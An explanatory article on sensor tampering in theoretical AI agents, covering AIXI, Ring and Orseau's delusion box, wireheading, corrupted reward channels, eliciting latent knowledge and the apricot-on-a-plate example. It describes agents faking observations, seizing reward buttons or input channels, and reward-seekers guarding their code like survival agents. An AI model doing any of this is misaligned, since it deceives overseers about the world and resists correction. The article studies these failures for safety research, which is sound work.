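# Sensor tampering: when agents predict the same observations and value different worlds

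## What are phenomenalist and physicalist reasoners, and what is said to separate them?

Sensor tampering is any change to a sensor, or to what stands in front of it, that breaks the usual link between the sensor's reading and the state of the world. Holding a match under a thermostat is tampering, and so is taping a photograph over a security camera. Theorists of artificial agents are interested in tampering because an agent may be able to do it to its own sensors. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to keep a lamp lit, and a camera is the machine's only source of information. The machine can get an image of a lit lamp by lighting the lamp or by putting a picture of a lit lamp in front of the lens. Theorists disagree about whether a machine that uses the picture has mistaken beliefs or merely has a goal its engineer did not intend.

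### Agents, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the usual model, an agent acts, its environment returns a reading, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of readings is the agent's observation stream, and the sequence of actions and readings is its history. The world state is the condition of the environment, including anything the sensors don't report. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each of many hypotheses about how the environment responds. After every reading, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the reading well. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this agent to a man playing a video game, who presses buttons, sees pixels, and holds in his head every game he might be playing.

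In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed that an agent start with every program that could be producing its data. His method fixes a universal computer, keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. The probability of a next symbol is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing that symbol next. If only two programs remained, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter would have eight times the weight of the longer, and the predictor would give its continuation a probability of 8/9. After a run of $n$ ones, the probability of a zero falls roughly as $1/n$, according to *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017). The method is attractive because of a guarantee that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves for weighted mixtures of predictors in general.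 The guarantee concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what then happened. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any one predictor in it by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. For a weight of $2^{-100}$ this is 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. However, no computer can carry out the full calculation.

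Marcus Hutter joined this kind of prediction to a rule for choosing actions and called the result AIXI. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant give, the action at step $k$, for an agent that plans as far as step $m$, is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the Solomonoff weights of the programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ on the universal computer $U$, print exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The bracket holds the total reward from now until step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent chooses the best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that might follow. The reward $r$ is a number that arrives from the environment along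 with the observation, so AIXI maximises a function of its own input.

### Two kinds of hypothesis

A robot has a one-pixel camera pointed at a lamp. The pixel reads 1 when light reaches it and 0 otherwise. Before the first reading, the robot either presses the lamp's switch or glues a glowing card over the lens. After that, it can only watch.

A phenomenalist hypothesis specifies only which observations follow which actions. For the robot, one such hypothesis is a program that accepts either action and then prints 1 forever, without modeling a lamp.

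A physicalist hypothesis describes a world and how the agent's observations arise within it. Here it would describe a room with a lamp, a switch, a camera and a robot arm, along with the laws that light obeys. A description like that predicts nothing about readings on its own, because nothing in it marks any event as something the robot observes. It needs a bridge rule, the part of a physicalist hypothesis that picks out which physical events count as the agent's observations and actions. The robot's bridge rule might equate a reading of 1 with a current in the photocell behind the lens, and the action "press" with a certain movement of the arm. (How much such a rule should count against a hypothesis is a dispute of its own.)

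*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory of agents that reason about the world containing them, defines a physicalist hypothesis more abstractly, as a pair $(\Phi, \Theta)$. Here $\Phi$ is a finite set of physical states of the universe, and $\Theta$ is a joint belief about computations and physics.

Many physicalist hypotheses can correspond to one phenomenalist hypothesis. In room A, the lamp starts dark and the switch works. In room B, the lamp is already lit and the switch is connected to nothing. If the robot presses the switch, it reads 1 in both rooms, because the lamp is lit and the lens is clear. If it glues on the card instead, it also reads 1 in both rooms, because the card glows. Both rooms therefore correspond to the same phenomenalist hypothesis, a program that prints 1 whichever action the robot takes. But once the card is on, the lamp is dark in room A and lit in room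 B. The probability the robot gives to each of these possibilities is a hidden-state belief, a probability for world states that its observations do not determine. There could be any number of such rooms, differing only in the contents of a cupboard that the camera never sees.

A related distinction concerns whether an agent treats itself as part of the physical world. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) uses "Cartesian" for an agent that treats its own thinking as separate from the world and linked to it only by sensory input bits and action output bits. He wants a "naturalized" replacement that can represent itself as a physical thing. Demski and Garrabrant call the same two kinds of agent "dualistic" and "embedded". A Cartesian agent can have a detailed model of the room, including the lamp and wiring, and still be unable to represent the possibility that a computer in the corner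 is doing its thinking.

### What an agent can value

What an agent believes is one matter and what it values is another. A utility function assigns a number to outcomes, and it can take different things as its input. An observation utility depends on the observation stream alone. A history utility depends on actions and observations together. A world-state utility depends on world states, whether or not anyone observes them. For the robot, one example of each gives these values per reading:

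| Utility function | Switch pressed, lamp lit | Card on, lamp dark (room A) | Card on, lamp lit (room B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: 1 if the pixel reads 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History: 1 if the pixel reads 1 and the robot pressed the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World state: 1 if the lamp is lit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the world-state utility tells the two card outcomes apart, since they share a history.

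Phenomenalist hypotheses are usually paired with observation utility, and physicalist hypotheses with world-state utility. AIXI probably explains much of this habit, because its hypotheses are programs that output readings and its utility is a sum of readings. The pairing isn't necessary, since a robot could believe in rooms and lamps, understand exactly what the card does, and still want only a 1 on its pixel.

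The opposite mixture is harder to arrange, though a utility function could refer to a program's internal state. For example, a program that prints the robot's readings might work by simulating room A, and the utility function could take as its input the bit in memory that stands for the lamp. Adele_L, a commenter on Bensinger's post, credits Alex Mennen with a similar version of AIXI, whose utility is a function of the environment. But a program's Solomonoff weight depends on its output and its length, and the shortest program that prints 1 after either action has no bit for the lamp. Houshalter, another commenter, doubted that anyone could write a utility function to "assign a sensible utility to the state of any arbitrary Turing machine".

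An agent that values what goes on inside a program may also be hard to label as phenomenalist or physicalist. It treats the program as a description of a world, and the instruction that copies part of the simulation to the output serves as a bridge rule. The same code can be either kind of hypothesis. It is phenomenalist if all that matters is which readings it gives for which actions.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* changes both the agent's hypotheses and its values. The agent's loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. The theory adds a condition that, roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better, so the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome. AIXI's utility function has no such condition built in. If AIXI and an agent of this design acted differently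 in the robot's place, their behaviour alone would not show whether the new kind of hypothesis or the new kind of value was responsible.

### The claim that only valuation differs

According to the valuation-only claim, a phenomenalist and a physicalist reasoner with the same history assign the same probabilities to future observations under every course of action, and any difference in their choices comes only from a difference in what they value. The claim therefore denies that the new kind of hypothesis is ever responsible for such a difference.

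That sentence is a reconstruction. Pieces of it are in print, but no published statement seems to match the whole.

The closest claim is one that Bensinger rejects. His post is a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, who argues that if the simplest explanation of AIXI's experience includes a description of AIXI's hardware, then AIXI will form "all the same beliefs as a naturalized reasoner". This is stronger than agreement about readings, since it covers all beliefs. It also applies only when the simplest explanation includes the hardware, and the simplest explanation for the robot with its card does not.

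Between them, two real commenters on the post stated most of the valuation-only claim, though neither drew the conclusion. One, jimrandomh, blamed the agent's values, arguing that an agent whose utility function takes only a sensory channel as input has "already lost". If the input is a world-model instead, jimrandomh wrote, the agent can find itself in the model and "the self-modeling problem vanishes immediately". Cyan defended the agent's beliefs, saying that a Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses are programs that implement whole models of the universe, including states of the universe without the agent, and that only its predictions are confined to the input. Cyan, a practising Bayesian statistician, compared this to the difference between a posterior distribution, which covers hypotheses, and a posterior predictive distribution, which covers the next data.

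Work outside the debate over agents supports the view that the two reasoners predict the same readings. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* argues that, since the laws of physics as we know them are computable, Solomonoff induction will match any concrete probability that physical theory supplies, "at least asymptotically, after many observations". *Law without law* (2017) claims perfect agreement in the usual regime of physics, then applies the method to more exotic domains. These claims are only about prediction, and their qualifications matter because an agent deciding whether to cover its lens for the first time has no long run of covered-lens readings to learn from.

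Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A fair comparison of the phenomenalist and the physicalist therefore has to match their priors first. If the physicalist gives room A a probability of 0.3 and room B a probability of 0.1, the phenomenalist's hypothesis "1 after either action" gets the sum, 0.4, and the same is done for every other group of rooms with matching readings. The two reasoners will then always agree about readings, because their priors were chosen to make them agree. The claim that they predict the same observations is much harder to defend if each starts from its own natural measure of simplicity.

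Bensinger thinks they would not. His main complaint is that AIXI has the wrong prior, which would be a fault in its beliefs even if its values were good. He also thinks some hypotheses are missing: "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis." An indexical hypothesis is a hypothesis about which thing in the world you are. His usual example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head because, under all its hypotheses, its readings continue afterwards. He writes in the comments that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

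Hutter apparently expects the problem not to matter in practice. Cole Wyeth, who had discussed it with him, gave a rough summary of his view in a comment about ten years after the post. According to Wyeth, Hutter expects an agent to learn about its own body, except possibly the part that produces and stores its actions, by using its camera to watch itself act.

Sensor tampering tests the valuation-only claim better than anvils do, because it leaves the agent running and holds the readings fixed while the world varies. An anvil destroys the sensor, and the two sides then argue about whether there are any more readings to predict. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, is a general-purpose version of the robot's card. With the card on, the pixel reads 1 whether the lamp is lit or dark, so two agents who disagree about gluing it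 there need not disagree about any reading. They may disagree about what is worth having, and also about how likely the lamp is to be lit behind the card. It isn't obvious that the valuation-only claim can account for the second disagreement, which isn't about any future reading and doesn't look like a preference either.

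## How does a delusion box work, and which agents choose to use it?

The card over the robot's lens is a crude way to tamper, because the robot can't remove it or change what it shows. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a more flexible device and asked what agents patterned on AIXI would do with it. They considered the question practical because any real agent will have much control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors. An agent can also find a shortcut to high utility without touching a sensor. Ring and Orseau point out that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon discover that it can do both by driving in circles.

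### Inside the box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains what we would ordinarily call the world, such as the lamp, the switch and the room, and at each step $t$ it produces an inner observation $o^e_t$. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It applies a function $d_t$ to the inner observation, and the agent receives only the result:

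$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent supplies the function. Each of its actions is a pair $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run at that step and $a^e_t$ goes to the inner environment as usual. The box starts with the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged.

With a one-pixel camera, the box can apply only four functions to a reading: leave it alone, flip it, always show 1, or always show 0. The card is equivalent to "always show 1", but the agent can send the box a new program at every step and press the lamp's switch in the same step. Ring and Orseau also assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment has no access to the program, so the lamp behaves the same way whatever the box shows.

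The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. It has to discover that certain readings follow certain actions. A phenomenalist hypothesis can express this kind of regularity, so an agent can learn to operate a delusion box without any model of the box itself.

### Four agents with one prior

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all choose actions by the same rule. If $h$ is the history so far and $ha$ is that history followed by action $a$, each agent picks the action with the highest value $v_t(ha)$, where

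$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

This is AIXI's rule in a more general form. The prior $\rho$ over programs need not use Solomonoff's weights, and the utility $u$ need not be the reward. The horizon function $w$ sets how much weight the agent now gives to utility at each future step.

The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Horizon |
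|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of the observation | The next $m$ steps count equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, and 0 otherwise | The next $m$ steps count equally |
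| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the history's prior probability | Only the step $m$ steps ahead counts |

The knowledge-seeker's utility is the least obvious. The quantity $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that are still consistent with the history, so an agent that makes it small has ruled out a lot of programs. (Ring and Orseau define utility as a number between 0 and 1, which $-\rho(h)$ isn't, but adding 1 to it would fix that without changing any choice.)

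The reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents have observation utilities. The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker have history utilities, because what counts as a surprise depends on what the agent did. None of the four utilities refers to the state of the inner environment.

### The reward-seeker's threshold

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace its reward with 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that there is a box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the environment containing a box, and let $r$ be the average reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone.

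If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least $P \cdot 1$ per step. This assumes the worst about the case where there is no box, namely that the agent then gets nothing. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most $P \cdot r + (1 - P) \cdot 1$, which assumes the best about the same case. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

$$P > P r + 1 - P, \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

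Suppose the robot's reward is its pixel reading, and the lamp has a loose wire, so honest work gives a reading of 1 only half the time. Then $r = 0.5$ and the threshold is $1/1.5$, or two thirds. With better wiring and $r = 0.9$, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The higher the average reward from honest work, the surer the agent has to be before this argument applies.

The threshold guarantees that the agent will have switched by then, but it may well switch much earlier. If there is no box, the program $d$ might have no effect. In that case, a robot that sends "always show 1" and also works the switch expects $P + (1 - P) r$, which is more than $r$ for any $P$ above zero, as long as $r$ is below 1. Ring and Orseau need the more pessimistic bound because, in an arbitrary environment without a box, the part of the action that carries $d$ could cause harm.

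A weaker point is the assumption, which Ring and Orseau make in a footnote, that the agent has already explored its environment and that $P$ is as high as the argument needs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument more confidently, saying that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. This is true, but the agent might not explore enough. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, notes that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour in some situations. An agent that earns 0.9 without the box might never try the unusual actions that would reveal it. I would therefore read the result as saying that a reward-seeker will use its box if it knows about it.

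"Delusion" is a slightly misleading name, because such an agent has no mistaken belief about the box. It reaches the threshold only if it is fairly confident that the box exists. If its reward arrives separately from the rest of the observation, it can overwrite the reward alone and keep watching the dark lamp. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but note that, unlike a human user, it can still reason and receive information from the world.

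The comparison with drugs goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains, which is why people call such behaviour "wireheading". Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats' bar for reinforcement-learning agents and calls it a natural extrapolation for agents without a reward signal.

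*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that uncertainty about the goal can also lead an agent to tamper with its reward. The agent takes a large reward to mean that something in the world is satisfactory, and has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't have this uncertainty, because its utility is defined as the reward.

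### Faking a goal and faking a prediction

The goal-seeking agent is in a hurry, since each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps that honest work would take. Honest work has to produce a satisfying string too, so $l$ can't be less than $n$. The agent can program the box to print the shortest string, which is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$. Honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$, whether or not there is a box. The box is better once

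$$P > 2^{\,n - l}$$

Suppose the robot's goal is to get three readings of 1 in a row, and the lamp's switch is five moves away. The pixel reads 0 during the moves, so the real route takes eight steps and is worth $1/256$. The faked string takes three steps and is worth $1/8$ if the box exists. The robot will use the box once $P$ exceeds $1/32$, or about 3%. If the switch is only one move away, the threshold rises to one half. If the robot can press the switch immediately, both routes take three steps and the threshold is 1, so by this argument the robot has no reason to use the box.

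For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on the rule that a predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$. Each time the agent predicts the most probable observation and receives a different one, it can discard every program that didn't predict what it received, and those programs held at least half the remaining weight.

Suppose that all the programs containing a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-10}$, and that the true program, which has to specify the whole inner environment, has a weight of $2^{-50}$. The agent makes about 10 errors in learning that there is a box, and about 50 in learning the whole environment. After the first 10, it can set the box to print zeros forever and never make another error.

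This argument is less complete than the ones for the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker. Ring and Orseau don't calculate the value of using the box or of leaving it alone. They say only that the agent will program the box "immediately" once it believes in the box. In the example, the advantage of using the box is also limited to at most about 40 correct predictions, and only those within the next $m$ steps count. An agent that had already learned the inner environment perfectly would gain nothing.

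Unlike the reward-seeker, a goal-seeker or prediction-seeker that uses the box has to replace its observations, so it stops finding out whether the lamp is lit.

### Why the knowledge-seeker stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent wants the surprises that the prediction-seeker avoids. Suppose, with the same numbers, that it fills its observation stream with the output of its own program. Every environment that contains a box would produce that output, so $\rho(h)$ can't fall below $2^{-10}$. If the agent watches the inner environment instead, it can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards $2^{-50}$. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its own input because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought, though he wasn't completely sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the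 only non-trivial utility function that can't be faked like this.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box. It might try the box to see how it works. Their argument applies to programs that destroy information, but the agent has no reason to avoid a program that flips every reading, because a flipped reading carries the same information as the original.

Their claim is about an idealised agent that knows the true environment when it forecasts the results of its actions, but still measures its knowledge by $\rho$. They "expect" the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau later proved that a learning knowledge-seeker becomes optimal in the long run for a class of horizon functions.

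That proof covers only deterministic environments, and noise causes problems. Suppose the agent watches a detuned television and records 20 pixels that it already believes to be random. Each pixel halves $\rho(h)$, so it falls by a factor of about a million, yet the agent has learned nothing. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that his 2011 agent might stare at such a screen forever, and that this could well be called self-delusion. The same weakness could bring the agent back to the box if the box had a source of randomness, which would make it as attractive as the television. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, says that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the environment if it can't predict the environment and the box can't generate random observations.

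The remedy is to base utility on how much the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses falls, so that 20 tosses of a coin it already believes to be fair add no utility. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an agent revised this way doesn't treat noise as information and avoids inescapable traps.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and that designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for other purposes. He proposes defining utility over a model of the world that the agent learns. His objection seems right to me for the robot, because a knowledge-seeker would press the switch to find out what it does and then have no further reason to keep the lamp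 lit.

### When the environment can change the agent

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They also add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. They consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can give itself a reward of 1 as long as its code is intact, but the reward is 0 if the environment replaces it. Its utility is therefore 1 in exactly the cases where the survival agent's is. They think the result holds more generally but don't prove it.

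A reward-seeker with a box therefore still has a reason to pay attention to the inner environment, which contains whatever could change its code. Someone who saw it guarding its hardware couldn't tell whether it valued reward or survival. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because using the box prevents them from seeing threats. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but Ring and Orseau argue that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, since an agent can survive without learning anything.

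A survival agent can also be too cautious. If an action causes the environment to delete the agent's code for a single step, the agent will eventually stop trying that action. It will then never find out whether the action later becomes harmless.

### Same predictions, different choices

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. He also observes that these arguments don't depend on how the agent calculates $\rho$. They apply to any prior, provided that the agent becomes confident enough that there is a box.

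The valuation-only claim applies here because all four agents have the same prior. Given the same history, they assign the same probability to the box's existence and to every observation that might follow an action. If the reward-seeker programs the box and the knowledge-seeker leaves it alone, the difference must come from their utility and horizon functions. The horizon can matter as much as the utility. If the goal-seeker gave equal weight to every step, reaching its goal in three steps would be worth no more than reaching it in eight, so it would have no reason to take the shortcut.

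The example shows that different values are enough to make agents behave differently. But all four agents use the same kind of hypothesis, so it doesn't show that phenomenalists and physicalists differ only in their values.

The box and honest work also produce different observations when the lamp has a loose wire. The box gives the reward-seeker only 1s, while honest work gives it 0s half the time, so the agent prefers the box for its better observations. In the original example the switch works perfectly, so $r = 1$ and the threshold is $1/(2 - 1)$, or 1, which no probability can exceed. A reward-seeker that is certain that its box works is then indifferent between lighting the lamp and faking the reading. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties lexicographically, so whether the lamp gets lit would depend on the order in which the actions were listed.

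## When do a tampered world and an honest one give the same observations?

If the switch works, the robot reads 1 whether it lights the lamp or covers its lens with the card, but it knows which it did. If a prankster glued on the card while the robot pressed the switch, the robot's knowledge of its own actions wouldn't reveal the tampering. "The same observations" therefore needs a more exact definition.

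### Three grades of sameness

In the weakest grade of match, two courses of events share an observation stream, meaning they produce the same readings in the same order, as pressing the switch and gluing on the card do. If chance affects the readings, we compare how probable each stream is under the two courses of events.

A stronger condition is a shared history, which requires the agent's actions to match as well. Pressing and gluing don't share a history. But if the robot glues on the card, its history is "card, 1" both in room A, where the lamp is dark and the switch works, and in a new room C, where the lamp is dark and the switch is broken.

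The strongest grade also covers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from the history so far. Two worlds $\mu$ and $\nu$ are indistinguishable if, under every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, every history $h$ has the same probability in both:

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

An agent can tell rooms A and C apart, because pressing the switch gives a reading of 1 in room A and 0 in room C. It can't tell room A from room B, where the lamp is already lit. A phenomenalist hypothesis describes exactly what a set of indistinguishable worlds have in common.

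Checking every policy sounds like a lot of work, but fixed sequences of actions are enough. The probability of a history $a_1 o_1 \ldots a_n o_n$ is a product of two parts:

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(o_i \mid h_{i-1} a_i)$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the history before step $i$. The first part depends only on the agent's policy, so it is the same in both worlds. If the second part is also the same in both worlds for every sequence of actions, no policy can produce a difference.

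### Tampering by the agent itself

When an agent tampers with its own sensors, the tampering is one of its actions, so it is in the agent's history of actions and observations. So are the programs that an agent sends to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent that fakes its readings can get the same observations as an honest agent, but not the same history. An observation utility doesn't depend on this difference, but the agent's beliefs still can.

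*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of looking for milk in a fridge. If you look in the fridge and see milk, you learn that there is milk. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look, you also see milk, but since you know about the picture, you have no reason to change your mind about whether the fridge contains any.

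An agent's history records its actions, but not necessarily their effects. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot's history includes the step into the shower but not the short circuit, so the robot might conclude that its owners want it to stand there.

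An agent can also tamper by accident. Suppose the arm that presses the lamp's switch occasionally knocks the glowing card over the lens, and this happens on a day when the wire is loose. The history is then "press, 1", the same as if the lamp had come on. Tampering by the agent usually gives only a shared stream, but it can give a shared history if the same action sometimes tampers and sometimes doesn't.

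### Tampering by someone else

Everitt and Hutter assume that the observed reward is genuine unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. They call this assumption "very natural", since people who train agents assume the agent receives the reward they send. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose of removing the agent's own incentive to tamper, but it rules out the most common way for a tampered world and an honest one to produce the same history.

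The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies a problem of this kind, which it calls "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* attributes the difficulty to facts that a prediction model "knows" but that are "not visible on camera". ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault. A robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, and the cameras show the same image as before. If a security system controls the vault, its actions and readings that night can be exactly what they would have been without the robber.

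More sensors make the robber's job harder. ARC suggests a small simulated world where the diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports weight, while two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. The robber must push diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and put something of the right weight on the plate. If the robber times this perfectly, the observation history is the same as in the honest world, but it differs if the plate is empty for even one step.

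A sensor can also fail without tampering. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". On a calm day, the jammed gauge gives the same reading as a working one. The two worlds then share a history of observations, but they are still distinguishable because the probability of a windy reading tomorrow differs between them.

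This difference lets an agent learn something from readings that fit both worlds. Suppose that the wind blows on three days in ten, independently of other days, and that the agent starts with a probability of 1% that the gauge has jammed. A working gauge shows "no wind" ten days running with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028, while a jammed one is certain to. After ten such days, the probability of a jam is

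$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.028} \approx 0.26$$

No single reading was inconsistent with a working gauge, but the agent should now be fairly suspicious.

### Differences that no action can reveal

Even this kind of learning is impossible when the worlds are indistinguishable. They give every history the same probability, so Bayes' rule never shifts any weight from one to the other.

The idea is much older than the delusion box. In 1956, Edward Moore studied simple machines that receive inputs, change state and emit outputs. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains, he called two states of a machine indistinguishable if every experiment, meaning a string of inputs, gives the same outcome from either starting state. For processes that involve chance, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) takes a similar definition from Castro and colleagues.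 They require the two states to give the same probabilities for what follows every finite sequence of actions, and the same immediate reward for every action.

Moore also proved that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can establish which state the machine started in. An experiment that answers one question changes the machine, so the answer to another is lost. An agent gets only one run through its world, so it may never learn which world it is in, even if the worlds are distinguishable by Moore's definition.

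In one proof, Everitt and colleagues construct two worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. In the first, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward, $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. The agent sees only the state and the observed reward. The second world replaces every true reward with $1 - \dot R(s)$ and every corruption function with $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the observed reward is the same in every state.

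Suppose the house robot spends each step either baking in the kitchen or standing in the shower:

| State | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward, original world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original world, the kitchen's reward is accurate and the shower's is fake. In the mirror world, the owners want the robot in the shower, and the kitchen's reward is misleading. Nothing the robot does in either room will help it tell which world it is in.

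The robot can lose a lot of reward by not knowing which world it is in. Ten steps in the kitchen are worth 8 in the original world and 2 in the mirror world, while ten steps in the shower are worth 0 and 10. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best policy for that world would get. If the robot always chooses the same room, its regret is 8 in one of the two worlds. Spending five steps in each room minimizes the worst-case regret, giving a regret of 4 in both worlds. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They find this unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

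Their remedy is to assume more. For example, the designers might guarantee that certain states, such as being back in the laboratory, have honest rewards. If the kitchen has such a guarantee, the mirror world is impossible and the robot should bake. The guarantee changes the robot's prior by excluding one of two worlds that still look exactly alike, without giving the robot any new reading or test. The robot's confidence that the shower's reward is fake is a belief about a hidden state, and it comes entirely from the designers' assumption.

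### Sameness can end

A tampered world and an honest one that give the same observations now may give different ones later. The fake can fail, as when a photograph falls off a camera. The loss can also have visible effects, for example if the vault's owner tries to sell the diamond and the buyer examines it. The honest world can also change in a way the fake doesn't. A real apricot shrivels, so a camera left running would eventually show something different from a photograph of a fresh one, even if the photograph never moved.

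A claim that two worlds give the same observations needs a time limit, because the observations can match for a hundred steps and differ at the next. An agent that cares only about the first hundred steps can ignore this, but an agent with a longer horizon has to predict when the difference will appear.

The claim also depends on which sensors and actions the agent has. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for a decision if the agent has immediate access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise. Neptune was latent for astronomers until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope.

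A latent variable can still be detectable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before they found it with a telescope. Two worlds are indistinguishable only if the variable that separates them leaves the probability of every reading unchanged, whatever the agent does. Few variables outside a constructed example are likely to meet that standard forever, but many more will meet it for as long as a particular agent is running.

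### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the control of advanced AI, uses a simpler example than the vault. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a designer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room. It also receives a reward signal from a human observer, who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. The article lists four ways for the agent to get the signal without the apricot:

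| What the agent does | What the observer sees | The button | Reward signal | Camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a real apricot on the plate | Apricot | Observer presses it | 1 | Apricot |
| Puts a fake apricot on the plate | Apricot | Observer presses it | 1 | Apricot |
| Takes control of the button | Empty plate | Agent presses it | 1 | Empty plate |
| Changes how the button affects the signal | Empty plate | Nobody presses it | 1 | Empty plate |
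| Takes control of the input channel | Empty plate | Nobody presses it | 1 | Empty plate |

The reward signal is 1 in every row, so an agent that values only the signal has no reason to prefer the real apricot. But the agent also observes the camera feed. The fake apricot reproduces all the honest observations only if it fools both the observer and the camera. In the last three rows, the camera still shows an empty plate, so the agent would have to fool it separately, for example by putting a television screen in front of it, as Arbital mentions.

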